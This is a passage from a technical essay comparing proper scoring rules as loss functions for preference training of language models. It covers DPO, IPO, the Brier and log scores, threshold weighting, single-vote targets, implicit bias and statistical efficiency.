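With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, only thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 contribute. The Brier score has ω(c) = 2, which gives an excess of 0.040. The log score has ω(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), which gives 0.154. These are the excess losses found earlier from Savage's curve, and ω is the curvature of that curve. (Buja and colleagues list the Brier weight as 1, which differs only by a constant factor.)

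The next table shows how much weight each rule puts on extreme thresholds, relative to its weight at a threshold of 0.5. The weights are symmetric, so a threshold of 0.01 has the same weight as one of 0.99.

| Scoring rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Exponential, and SBA with λ = −0.5 | 1 | 4.6 | 127 |
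| SBA with λ = 0.5 | 1 | 21 | 6,300 |

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. Buja and colleagues point out that the exponential loss emphasises extreme probabilities even more than the log score does. They suspect that boosting, the classification method that uses this loss, succeeds despite it.

For a pair whose label favours the first response, the gradient in v is the product of three quantities:

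(1 − q) × ω(q) × slope of the link at v.

At a margin of v = −5, the forecast error is 0.993, close to its maximum. The logistic link has a slope of only 0.0066 there, so changing the margin barely changes the forecast. The log score's weight of 150 exactly cancels this small slope, so its gradient equals the error. The Brier score's weight is only 2, so its gradient stays close to zero. SBA with λ = 0.5 has a weight of about 68,000, which makes its gradient much larger than the error.

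The weak response to contradicted labels therefore comes from combining the Brier score with the logistic link. IPO combines the Brier score with a linear link, whose slope is constant, and its gradient is 2(1 − v). The gradient is 12 at v = −5, six times its value at v = 0, and −4 at v = 3, where it pulls the margin back towards 1. Buja and colleagues call a link canonical for a scoring rule when the weight and the slope cancel, as they do for the log score with the logistic link and for the Brier score with the linear link. They still recommend a link such as the logistic for the Brier score, because the linear link can give probabilities below 0 or above 1. In preference training, following that advice would greatly reduce the influence of contradicted labels.

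How much the extreme thresholds should count depends on how the developer uses the forecasts. If a reward model only has to pick the better of two responses, only the threshold of one half matters. DPO turns forecasts into a language model's odds, so the extreme thresholds matter a lot. With β = 0.1, raising a forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by more than ten billion.

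### The dispute over tiny probabilities

Forecasters disagree about whether extreme probabilities deserve so much weight. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log score is hypersensitive to tiny probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.001, the excess log score is 0.0014, the same as for stating 0.526 when the truth is 0.5. Under the Brier score, the same error is no worse than stating 0.5009 when the truth is 0.5. A forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinite log score if it happens. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, summarise the objection that the forecaster's average can never recover after one such mistake.

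Selten preferred the Brier (quadratic) score for a property he called neutrality. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) explains that a neutral rule has the same excess loss when p is true and the forecast is q as when q is true and the forecast is p. Selten proved that only the quadratic rule is neutral, and Savage had earlier shown the same for yes-or-no events. The log score is far from neutral and penalizes overconfidence more than excessive caution. Its excess loss is 1.61 if the truth is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.99, but only 0.64 if the truth is 0.99 and the forecast is 0.5.

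Defenders of the log score reply that someone who was certain and wrong deserves an unbounded penalty. Merkle and Steyvers cite an argument by Johnstone (2011) that compares the forecaster to a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Such a gambler would stake everything on one outcome only if certain of it, and would be ruined if wrong. Bickel adds that a Bayesian who is unsure which of two forecasters to trust compares the probabilities each gave to what happened, and that the log score is the only rule consistent with this comparison. The comparison rules out a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of zero, however good the rest of their record.

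The disagreement depends partly on whether a stated probability of zero is meant exactly or has been rounded. A person who says 0 but means "less than one in a hundred" can receive an infinite penalty just for rounding. A preference model cannot make this mistake, because σ(v) is never exactly 0 or 1 at a finite margin.

Selten's objection to the log score also has less force in training than in scoring, because training responds to the slope of the loss. With the logistic link, the log score is about 10 at v = −10 and keeps rising as v falls, but its gradient never exceeds 1, so no label can have more than twice the weight of a label on an undecided pair. The gradients of the exponential loss and SBA are unbounded. At v = −10, SBA with λ = 0.5 has a weight of about 820,000, so one contradicted pair could dominate a large batch unless the developer clips the gradient. Hypersensitivity is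 therefore a more serious concern for these two losses than for the log score.

### How the ranking of forecasters changes

The different weights of two scoring rules might matter little if the rules usually ranked imperfect forecasters in the same order, and early studies suggested that they did. Bickel tested this on five years of midterm results from 1,030 students in a graduate decision analysis course at Stanford. Students gave a probability to each of the four possible answers on all 15 questions. The instructors used the log score, and Bickel rescored the exams with the quadratic and spherical scores.

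Over the whole exam, the rankings were almost identical, with rank correlations between 0.991 and 0.997, where 1 means the same order. The rankings differed more on individual questions. On one, a tenth of the students would have lost at least 21 per cent in rank if the instructors had used the quadratic score instead of the log score.

These reversals occur because, with four possible answers, the quadratic and spherical scores also depend on how a student spreads probability over the wrong answers, while the log score depends only on the probability of the right one. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, and Bickel shows that with two possible answers all three rules rank forecasters identically on any single question. For preference pairs, rankings can differ only when scores are averaged over several comparisons, because the rules differ in how many small errors equal a large one.

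Merkle and Steyvers studied that case using forecasts of world events that members of the public had entered on a website. Ten of these people had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions. The rank correlation between their Brier and log scores was only 0.15. One forecaster, who often stated extreme probabilities, fell from third place under the Brier score to tenth under the log score, and four others moved by four places. With only ten people the correlation is imprecise, but the forecaster's fall shows that a few confident errors can sharply lower someone's rank under the log score.

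They then compared 624 forecasters with the group's average forecast. The average beat 519 of them under the Brier score but only 333 under another strictly proper rule, which puts most of its weight on low thresholds. That rule heavily penalises a low forecast for an event that happens. In these data an event usually meant a change in the status quo, and the average forecast tended to miss such changes.

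A lopsided rule of this kind has no counterpart in ordinary preference training, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and so the weight at a threshold c must equal the weight at 1 − c. Among the symmetric rules that Merkle and Steyvers tried, including the log and Brier scores, the average consistently beat just over 80 per cent of individuals. The reversal between the Brier and log scores is therefore more relevant to preference models.

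Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. A developer who selects among trained reward models by their loss on held-out pairs could therefore choose a different model under the Brier score than under the log score, even if neither score was used in training.

### Training with losses that share an optimum

Experiments outside preference learning suggest that when losses share an optimum, the path training takes towards it can still matter a good deal, although none of these experiments compares the log and Brier scores on yes-or-no labels. In the university textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with two logarithmic losses. The usual one is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The alternative depends only on the probability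 of the class the model ranks highest and whether that class is correct. If it is correct, the loss is minus the logarithm of its probability. Otherwise, the loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability given to the other classes.

On MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, the two losses gave equivalent results, though the alternative took longer to converge. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual loss reached about 67 per cent accuracy and the alternative 54 per cent, even after tuning. Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the gap to a noisier loss surface. They describe both losses as strictly proper for the probability that the model's prediction is correct, and say they have identical solutions.

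The two losses share an optimum when the labels are nearly certain, as they are for most of these images, but not in general. Suppose that the likeliest of ten classes has a true probability of 0.9. Under the alternative, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.325. A nearly uniform forecast that slightly favours an impossible class has a loss of only about 0.105, because that class is always wrong but the forecast leaves about 90 per cent for the others. With only two classes the losses are identical, so the experiment has no direct equivalent for preference pairs.

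*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) studies assessors, which are models that predict how well another model will do on a given example. In experiments on tabular data, training an assessor to predict log scores and then converting its predictions into quadratic (Brier) or spherical scores often worked better than training it to predict those scores directly. The conversion loses no information, so the benefit must come from the learning process. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that the log score makes the assessor more sensitive to rare, confident errors, and that this would help less on a dataset where low probabilities for the correct class were common. However, the scores in these experiments were what the assessor predicted, and its own training loss was a separate choice.

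Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of how a shared optimum can fail to help in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*. They train models to reconstruct an unknown signal from noisy measurements and express how uncertain the reconstruction is. One of their losses is the energy score, a strictly proper scoring rule for continuous quantities. The other, which they introduce, penalises a model when its stated uncertainty ranges contain the truth too often or too rarely. Both losses have the true distribution as their only global minimum.

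To compare the two loss surfaces, Remy and colleagues built a small example with eight unknown quantities and four measurements. They varied the model's mean and spread, and chose the formula for the mean so that training could become stuck at a wrong value. At that value, the energy score hardly changed with the spread, so noise in the gradients could easily hide the signal to widen it. The coverage loss was much steeper and favoured a wider spread, which would have made the model's uncertainty reflect its error even though the mean was still wrong. The coverage loss produced calibrated models on all three of their image-reconstruction problems, while models trained with the energy score remained overconfident on most of them.

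The example is artificial, and the coverage loss is not a scoring rule for single outcomes, but the Brier score with a logistic link has a similar flat region. At v = −5 its gradient is 0.013, while other pairs in the same batch can have gradients of up to 0.30. If those pairs push the shared parameters the other way, the model may stay wrong about the contradicted pair for a long time, even though the loss has its minimum in the right place.

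## What happens when each pair is labelled only once

The calculations so far treat the preference probability p as known, but a training set rarely has enough votes per pair to estimate it well. Most preference datasets hold one vote per pair, so the observed frequency with which the first response wins is 0 or 1, even if raters as a whole would split 80 to 20. With a few more votes, the observed frequency is still often 0 or 1. If p = 0.8, three raters all agree on 52 per cent of pairs, and five raters on 33 per cent.

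If a network fits the observed label frequencies pair by pair, the outcome depends on how the loss treats a pair whose labels all agree. Losses with the same population minimiser can treat such a pair quite differently.

### The target margin for a single vote

With one label per pair, the expected loss is φ(v), where v is the margin of the response that won. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses fall towards zero as v grows but never reach it, so no finite margin minimises them. The squared, hinge and truncated quadratic losses all reach zero at v = 1. Beyond that point, the squared loss rises again, while the other two stay at zero.

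The link, which converts the model's margin v into a forecast, explains most of this. For a unanimous pair, every strictly proper scoring rule gives the lowest expected loss to a forecast of 1. The logistic link reaches 1 only at an infinite margin, whereas the squared loss's linear link reaches it at v = 1. A developer who changes the scoring rule but keeps the logistic link is therefore still training the model towards an infinite margin.

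SBA with positive λ has no minimum because it falls without limit as the margin grows, and KLIEP and LSIF have no minimum either. Kim and colleagues derive these losses from a divergence that is never negative, but the training losses can be negative because they omit a term that depends only on p, which for these losses grows without limit as p approaches 1. In a one-vote dataset, the observed frequencies for every pair also break the proofs' assumption of nonzero probabilities.

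An infinite target matters only if training moves the margin far towards it. As before, suppose that each margin moves independently at a speed proportional to its weight. Here each margin starts at zero, and the developer sets the learning rate for each loss so that the margin initially rises by 0.5 per unit of time. The table gives the margin after 10, 100 and 1,000 units of time.

| Loss | Minimum for one vote | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
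|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | At an infinite margin | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Savage (Brier, logistic link) | At an infinite margin | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Exponential | At an infinite margin | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | At an infinite margin | 2.5 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| KLIEP | None; the loss has no lower bound | 3.2 | 25.7 | 251 |
| SBA, λ = 0.5 | None; the loss has no lower bound | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
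| Squared (IPO) | At v = 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | At v = 1 and above | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scoring rule changes how much a model learns from a single vote in a given time, even though it can't change the final target. The logistic loss, the Savage loss and SBA with λ = −0.5 all have the same population minimiser, but after 1,000 units of time their margins are 6.9, 4.5 and 11.1. With β = 0.5, the trained models' odds of the winning response are then about a million, 7,500 and four billion times the reference model's.

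Under SBA with λ = 0.5, the margin grows faster as it gets larger and reaches infinity after about seven units of time. Real training takes discrete steps, so the problem appears as a very large gradient. Kim and colleagues saw such gradients when R = e^(−v) became very small, so they clipped R. For summarisation they set the limit at 0.025, which corresponds to a margin of 3.7. Clipping gives the loss a floor, so it becomes flat at large margins, like the hinge loss, instead of pushing the margin towards infinity. The scaling of the loss also mattered, since a version without SBA's scaling failed with numerical errors at every λ they tried from 1.2 upwards.

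IPO's single-vote targets also average to its population minimiser, 2p − 1. If p = 0.8, a vote sets the target at +1 with probability 0.8 and at −1 with probability 0.2, so the average is 0.6. Under the logistic loss, the targets are plus and minus infinity, which have no meaningful average.

### The argument that DPO's regularisation fails

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO because of these infinite targets. They start from a general objective, which is to maximise

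E[Ψ(p(y preferred to y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the model being trained, y′ comes from the distribution that produced the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds log(q/(1 − q)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO, with τ in place of β.

Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability p from 0.99 to 0.9933 adds as much reward under this objective as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. As preferences approach certainty, the reward term therefore overwhelms the penalty. If there are two responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and τ = 1, then the optimal odds of the better response are 9 when p = 0.9 and 99 when p = 0.99. When p = 1, the optimal odds are infinite for any value of τ.

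Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is worse with finite data. Even if the true probability of preferring one response is 0.8, a handful of votes can easily all favour the same response. The model that minimises DPO's loss on those votes then gives the other response a probability of zero, however large τ is.

RLHF uses the same log score, but its separate reward model provides some protection. Fitting frequencies of 0 and 1 would require infinite rewards here too, but in practice developers regularise the reward model and it underfits. The language model then optimises finite rewards, so the penalty still has an effect. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to combining an unbounded Ψ with the lack of a separate reward model.

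IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, Ψ(q) = q, which cannot exceed 1. For each labelled pair, its loss pulls the change in the model's log-odds from the reference model towards 1/(2τ). This is the loss (v − 1)² with β = 2τ. The regularisation strength again controls how far the model moves. In the two-response example with p = 1, the optimal probability of the better response is σ(1/(2τ)), which is 51 per cent for τ = 10, 62 per cent for τ = 1 and 99 per cent for τ = 0.1.

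Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a problem with no prompt and three responses, a, b and c. The dataset held one vote on each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The model consisted of three adjustable numbers, which a softmax converted into probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps with each loss, at several values of τ and with ten random seeds. DPO put nearly all the probability on a at every τ. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when τ was large. Solving for IPO's minimum gives probabilities of 45, 32 and 23 per cent for a, b and c at τ = 1, and 96, 3 and 0.1 per cent at τ = 0.1.

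A second experiment concerned responses that never win. Azar and colleagues expect these to be much more common in real data, because a small dataset drawn from a huge space of responses will contain many responses only once. They report that DPO drives the probability of such a response to zero at every τ. But the printed dataset contains only a win for a over b and a win for b over a. With only those two votes, neither loss depends on c, so this dataset cannot account for the reported result. The claim is still correct for any response that loses at least once and never wins, because lowering its probability always reduces DPO's loss.

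### The costs of a finite target

IPO's target is a fixed change from the reference model, which may be too small to reverse a strong initial preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model makes the losing response more probable by a log-odds of more than 1/(2τ), a model with zero IPO loss still gives that response the higher probability. At τ = 0.1 the threshold is a log-odds of 5, or odds of about 148 to 1. Whole responses can easily differ by more than this, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. With enough training, DPO's margin would overcome any such gap.

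A bounded target for each pair doesn't limit how far the model as a whole can move from the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang and Huang, 2023) argues that neither DPO nor IPO applies the Kullback–Leibler penalty properly, because the preference data and the reference model cover different responses. An example in Azar and colleagues' own appendix supports this objection. If the reference model can produce three responses but the data compare only two, every model with the right odds between those two minimises IPO's loss, whatever probability it gives to the third.

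### What restrains DPO in practice

Tang and colleagues repeated the three-response experiment with all six of their losses at β = 1. Models trained with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged on response a, while those trained with the hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses stayed closer to the reference. Tang and colleagues still consider the first three losses reasonably well behaved in practice, where preferences are "almost never deterministic".

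That reply is about the true probabilities, whereas Azar and colleagues' finite-data argument is about the recorded votes. A pair with p = 0.8 still has an observed frequency of 0 or 1 if only one person labels it, so the reply works only if the model pools votes across pairs. If a model cannot tell ten pairs apart, and eight of their ten votes favour the response with some feature, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, just as it would be if ten people had split 8 to 2 on a single pair. Language models share their parameters across all pairs, so they pool votes to some extent, but a large network can also memorise individual votes. The three-response experiment had only three votes, all consistent with one ranking, so there were no conflicting votes to average.

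Tang and colleagues also point out that the gradient vanishes as the margin grows, so in the table above, each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 2.3 to DPO's margin. The vanishing gradient slows training less with the optimisers that developers normally use. Adam, for example, divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, so the steps shrink less than the gradients do. Azar and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, which lets a parameter move by up to about 180 in 18,000 steps. This probably helps explain why their DPO models became nearly deterministic.

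Stopping early limits overfitting more dependably, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that it can help. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained for a single pass through the data. Each vote then contributes to only one step, and a pair's margin grows further only if updates from other pairs also increase it through the shared parameters. The infinite target is therefore a poor predictor of the margins after a short run. But if early stopping is what keeps DPO near the reference model, then the learning rate and the number of steps partly control that distance, which in theory is the role of β.

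### Regularisation close to the reference model

At the start of training every margin is zero, and Tang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to study what happens nearby. Let ρ be the log of the odds change relative to the reference model, so that v = βρ. Averaged over the data, the loss is approximately

φ(0) + φ′(0) β E[ρ] + ½ φ″(0) β² E[ρ²].

Since φ′(0) is negative, the second term rewards raising the odds of preferred responses. The third term penalises the squared distance from the reference model and is lowest when ρ is zero for every pair. Every smooth loss therefore contains some regularisation, even without an added penalty.

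Completing the square turns the approximation into (kβρ − 1)², up to constants, where k = |φ″(0)/φ′(0)|. A loss with coefficient β therefore behaves like IPO with coefficient kβ close to the reference model.

| Loss | φ′(0) | φ″(0) | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Savage | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| SBA, s = 4, any λ | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared (IPO) | −2 | 2 | 1 |
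| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 |

By this measure, DPO needs twice IPO's β for the same regularisation. k depends only on the link, and the logistic, Savage and SBA losses share a link, so they have the same k. Differentiating the link formula shows that k is twice the link's slope at v = 0. That slope is ¼ for the logistic link and ½ for both the exponential loss's link, σ(2v), and the squared loss's linear link. Close to the reference model, changing the scoring rule but keeping the link only rescales the loss, and a developer can offset that with the learning rate.

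The ratio k does not predict what happens later in training. It groups the exponential loss with the squared loss, but when Tang and colleagues trained language models at large values of β, the exponential loss produced about as much drift from the reference model as the logistic and Savage losses did. The squared and truncated quadratic losses produced less drift.

The difference comes from the tail of the loss, its shape at large margins. From about v = 3, the exponential and logistic losses have almost the same weight, and both keep raising the margin with diminishing force, whereas the truncated quadratic and squared losses do not push it beyond v = 1. For a single vote, the expansion would place the logistic loss's minimum at v = 2, but the true gradient there is still about a quarter of its initial size. The expansion's error depends on v = βρ, and the optimal v for an isolated pair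 depends only on p, so raising β reduces ρ without making the expansion more accurate at the end of training.

The squared-distance term averages over responses in the dataset, whereas the Kullback–Leibler penalty in RLHF averages over responses that the current model would write. Tang and colleagues constructed a one-parameter example in which the squared distance has several local minima, some of them far from the reference model. Training could settle in one of those distant minima, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is still large.

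### What gradient descent selects on separable data

When one-vote labels allow every margin to be positive at once, many models fit all the votes. Losses with infinite targets then have no minimum, so which of these models is learned depends on the path of training. Mathematicians understand this best for linear models, in which each response has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. A pair's margin is w · d, where w is the vector of weights and d is the difference between the two responses' features. The data are linearly separable if some w makes every margin positive, which is easy when there are more features than pairs.

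In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss then makes w grow without limit while its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, in which the smallest margin is as large as possible for a given length of w. The loss has no explicit term for this criterion. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains why the criterion matters: standard theory guarantees better performance on new data for predictors with large margins.

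The proof relies on the tail of the loss. Once all margins are large, a pair with margin v has a weight of approximately e^(−v), so a pair with a margin of 10 has about 22,000 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 20. As w grows, the pairs with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, and w turns towards the direction that increases their margins.

The theorem covers any smooth, decreasing loss that has a lower bound, an exponential tail and a slope that does not vanish at very negative margins. It also covers the exponential loss if the steps are small enough, and so too SBA with λ = −0.5, which is the exponential loss with a different β. The theorem does not cover the Savage loss, whose slope vanishes at very negative margins, so training with it could leave some pairs on the wrong side. Nor does it cover SBA with positive λ, which has no lower bound, or the squared and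 hinge losses, which reach their minimum at a finite margin.

In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) studied convex losses with heavier tails, which fall like a power of the margin, such as 1/(1 + v). For that loss, a pair with a large margin keeps about a quarter of the weight of a pair with half that margin, however long training continues. Four or more easy pairs can therefore permanently outweigh one hard pair. In an example with three clusters of points, a distant cluster moves the classifier away from the maximum-margin direction under power-law losses but not under the exponential loss. If the tail falls like 1/v, the smallest margin for a fixed length of w can shrink in proportion to 1/√n on some datasets of n points.

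Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power lead gradient descent to the maximum-margin direction, while losses with heavier tails do not.

None of the preference losses discussed so far has a power-law tail, so for a linear model trained to the limit, the log score, the exponential loss and SBA with λ = −0.5 all lead to the same direction of w. They differ in how fast w grows. If the weight falls like e^(−av), the margins grow like (log t)/a with training time t. The value of a is 1 for the log score and ½ for SBA with λ = −0.5, which is why SBA's margins in the first table grow about twice as fast in the long run. A classifier's yes-or-no predictions depend only on the direction of w, but in DPO the size of the margins also determines how far the language model moves from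 the reference model, so two losses that produce the same rankings can still produce different language models.

### From linear models to language models

These theorems describe a limit that preference training is unlikely to approach. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

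The results also depend on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive methods such as Adam change which direction training selects. Kim and colleagues used RMSprop, and Tang and colleagues used Adafactor. Like Adam, both optimisers rescale the step for each parameter, so two losses that select the same direction under gradient descent might select different ones under these optimisers.

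Language models are also far from linear. Nacson and colleagues extend the maximum-margin result to networks with many layers but no nonlinear functions between them, and Ji and colleagues cite extensions to some nonlinear networks. These extensions don't cover a pre-trained language model whose margin is a difference of log-probabilities summed over tokens. In the linear theorems, the starting point stops mattering as the weights grow, but preference training starts from a model that already writes well, and developers want the result to stay close to it.

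## Sample efficiency and models that cannot fit the data

Suppose that n raters vote on a pair, that k of them prefer the first response, and that the model can choose a forecast q for this pair without affecting any other pair. The average loss over the votes is

(k/n) L₁(q) + (1 − k/n) L₀(q),

where L₁ is the charge when the first response wins and L₀ the charge when it loses. This is also the expected loss of q when the true probability is k/n, so every strictly proper score has its minimum at q = k/n. If eight of ten raters prefer the first response, the log, Brier and spherical scores all lead to 0.8, and none of them makes better use of the votes than another.

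Scoring rules can give different results only when one parameter affects several pairs. A reward model for three responses has only two independent reward differences to fit three pairs, and a language model shares its parameters across the whole dataset. Such a model usually cannot match every observed frequency, even if it can represent the true probabilities, because the frequencies contain sampling noise. The scoring rule then affects how training divides the error among the pairs.

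### Efficiency when the model is correct

Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, set out the theory of fitting a model by minimising any proper score. If the model is correct, the fitted parameter converges on the true one. With n comparisons its variance is approximately V/n, where

V = K⁻¹ J K⁻¹.

Here J is the average squared gradient of the loss at the true parameter, and K is the average curvature of the loss there. Statisticians call V a sandwich variance because J sits between two copies of K⁻¹. For the log score, J and K both equal the Fisher information, so V is J⁻¹. Classical theory shows that no well-behaved estimator has a lower variance in large samples. Multiplying a loss by a constant does not change V, so differences in efficiency do not come from the scale of the loss.

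A one-parameter model shows how large the differences can be. Suppose the true value of θ is 1, and half the comparisons have a margin of θ and the other half 2θ. The true preference probabilities are then 0.73 and 0.88. In a second version, the margins are θ and 4θ, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.98. The table gives the efficiency of four scores, all using the logistic link. A score's efficiency is the log score's variance divided by that score's variance.

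| Scoring rule | Efficiency, margins 1 and 2 | Efficiency, margins 1 and 4 | Weight on the lopsided pairs, margins 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| Brier | 91% | 52% | 11% |
| Exponential, β halved (SBA, λ = −0.5) | 98% | 81% | 83% |
| SBA, λ = 0.5 | 85% | 60% | 99% |

An efficiency of 52 per cent means the Brier score needs nearly twice as many comparisons as the log score for the same precision. The last column shows why. Each half of the data gives its own estimate of θ, and fitting the model in effect averages the two. The best average weights each estimate by its precision, which puts 59 per cent of the weight on the lopsided pairs. Their labels are nearly always the same, but their margin changes four times as fast with θ as that of the other pairs, so the rare upsets are informative. The Brier score gives the lopsided pairs little weight, while SBA with λ =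 0.5 gives them almost all of it.

With a logistic link, each score multiplies the log score's gradient by a factor that depends only on the size of the margin. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, V is lowest when this factor is the same for every comparison in the data, as it always is for the log score. If most margins are similar in size, or close to zero, the factor hardly varies for the other scores either, so the choice of score makes little difference. With true margins of 0.5 and 1, for example, the Brier score is 99 per cent efficient. The loss of efficiency can be large only if the data mix close pairs with lopsided ones.

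These figures hold in the limit of many votes and few parameters. Even in the one-parameter example, fifty votes can be too few, since they have about a 40 per cent chance of all agreeing when the true probability is 0.98. A language model may have far more parameters than there are comparisons, and training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The figures are therefore useful for judging which comparisons each score uses well, but not for predicting how much data a particular training run would need. Dawid and colleagues point out that a score other than the log score may make up for its lower efficiency by being more robust or easier to compute.

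### What the lost efficiency costs

Needing twice as many comparisons may not cost much in the quality of the final model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how far preference data can raise the average reward of a language model's responses. In their model each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a Kullback–Leibler budget of D for moving away from the reference model, the gain in average reward is at most

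s √(2 min{D, log(1 + 2aM)}),

where a is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

This upper bound holds whatever the training loss, and even without a reward model. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the reward of any other response. At best, a developer can use the data to pick the best relevant response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like the square root of log M.

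The matching lower bound is narrower. To prove it, Aouad and colleagues choose which pairs to compare, taking every pair from a set of about √(2M) responses, and use each response's expected reward given all the results. They do not show that a network trained with the log score, the Brier score or any other particular loss comes near the limit. Their experiments use only the logistic loss. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain, and a curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse.

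If a loss with half the efficiency acts like a dataset of half the size, the formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Going from 120,000 comparisons to 60,000 lowers the data limit by about 3 per cent when a = 1, and by 6.5 per cent when a = 0.001. The true reduction could be larger, because real reward models also generalise to responses they have never seen, which the assumption of independent rewards rules out. Still, when extra data adds this little, the effect of even the Brier score's 52 per cent efficiency might be hard to detect in the finished model.

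### Telling good forecasts from bad ones

A developer can also use a score to choose between existing models. Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, ask how many samples this takes. They call a loss sample-proper, for a given sample size, if the true distribution is very likely to have a lower average loss on the sample than any one candidate that is far from it. For the log score, on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/δ) samples are enough, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. Here ε is the candidate's distance from the truth and δ is the accepted chance of error.

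Suppose the true probability for a single preference pair is 0.7, and a developer wants a 95 per cent chance that the forecast of 0.7 scores better than a rival forecast. A normal approximation gives roughly the following numbers of votes.

| Rival forecast | Votes needed, log score | Votes needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 57 |

The Brier score needs the same number of samples to rule out either rival, because both are equally far from 0.7. The log score needs fewer samples than the Brier score to rule out the overconfident rival and slightly more to rule out the cautious one.

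Haghtalab and colleagues show that the log score fails a different requirement, which they call concentration. It requires the average loss on a modest sample to be close to the expected loss. Their counterexample is a candidate that assigns zero probability to one of many equally likely outcomes. Its expected loss is infinite, but a small sample will probably miss that outcome, so the average loss will be finite. Preference models have a milder version of the problem. If a reward model has a margin of −20 on one comparison in a thousand, these errors add 0.02 to its expected log score, but a test set of 500 comparisons has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them. Under the Brier score they add only 0.001, so missing them hardly changes the estimate.

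When there are three or more outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Text prediction involves a vast number of possible sequences, so developers who want another score must either compute additional probabilities or give up strict propriety. A preference pair has only two outcomes, so preference training can use many strictly proper scores without computing additional probabilities.

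### Different compromises with unlimited data

Efficiency is how quickly a model reaches its target, but a misspecified model's target depends on the score. Dawid and colleagues show that with unlimited data, the fitted model is the one with the lowest excess loss under the score used. This excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the log score and the squared distance for the Brier score. More data makes the fit more precise but does not bring these targets together.

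For example, a model might have rewards fixed at 2θ, θ and 0 for three responses, A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent and A to C 95 per cent. No value of θ gives all three probabilities, because a forecast of 0.6 for the two close pairs requires θ = 0.41 and a forecast of 0.95 for A over C requires θ = 1.47. If the three pairs are equally common, optimizing each score gives the following compromises.

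| Scoring rule, logistic link | Fitted θ | Forecast for the close pairs (true value 0.60) | Forecast for A over C (true value 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Log | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Exponential, β halved | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| SBA, λ = 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

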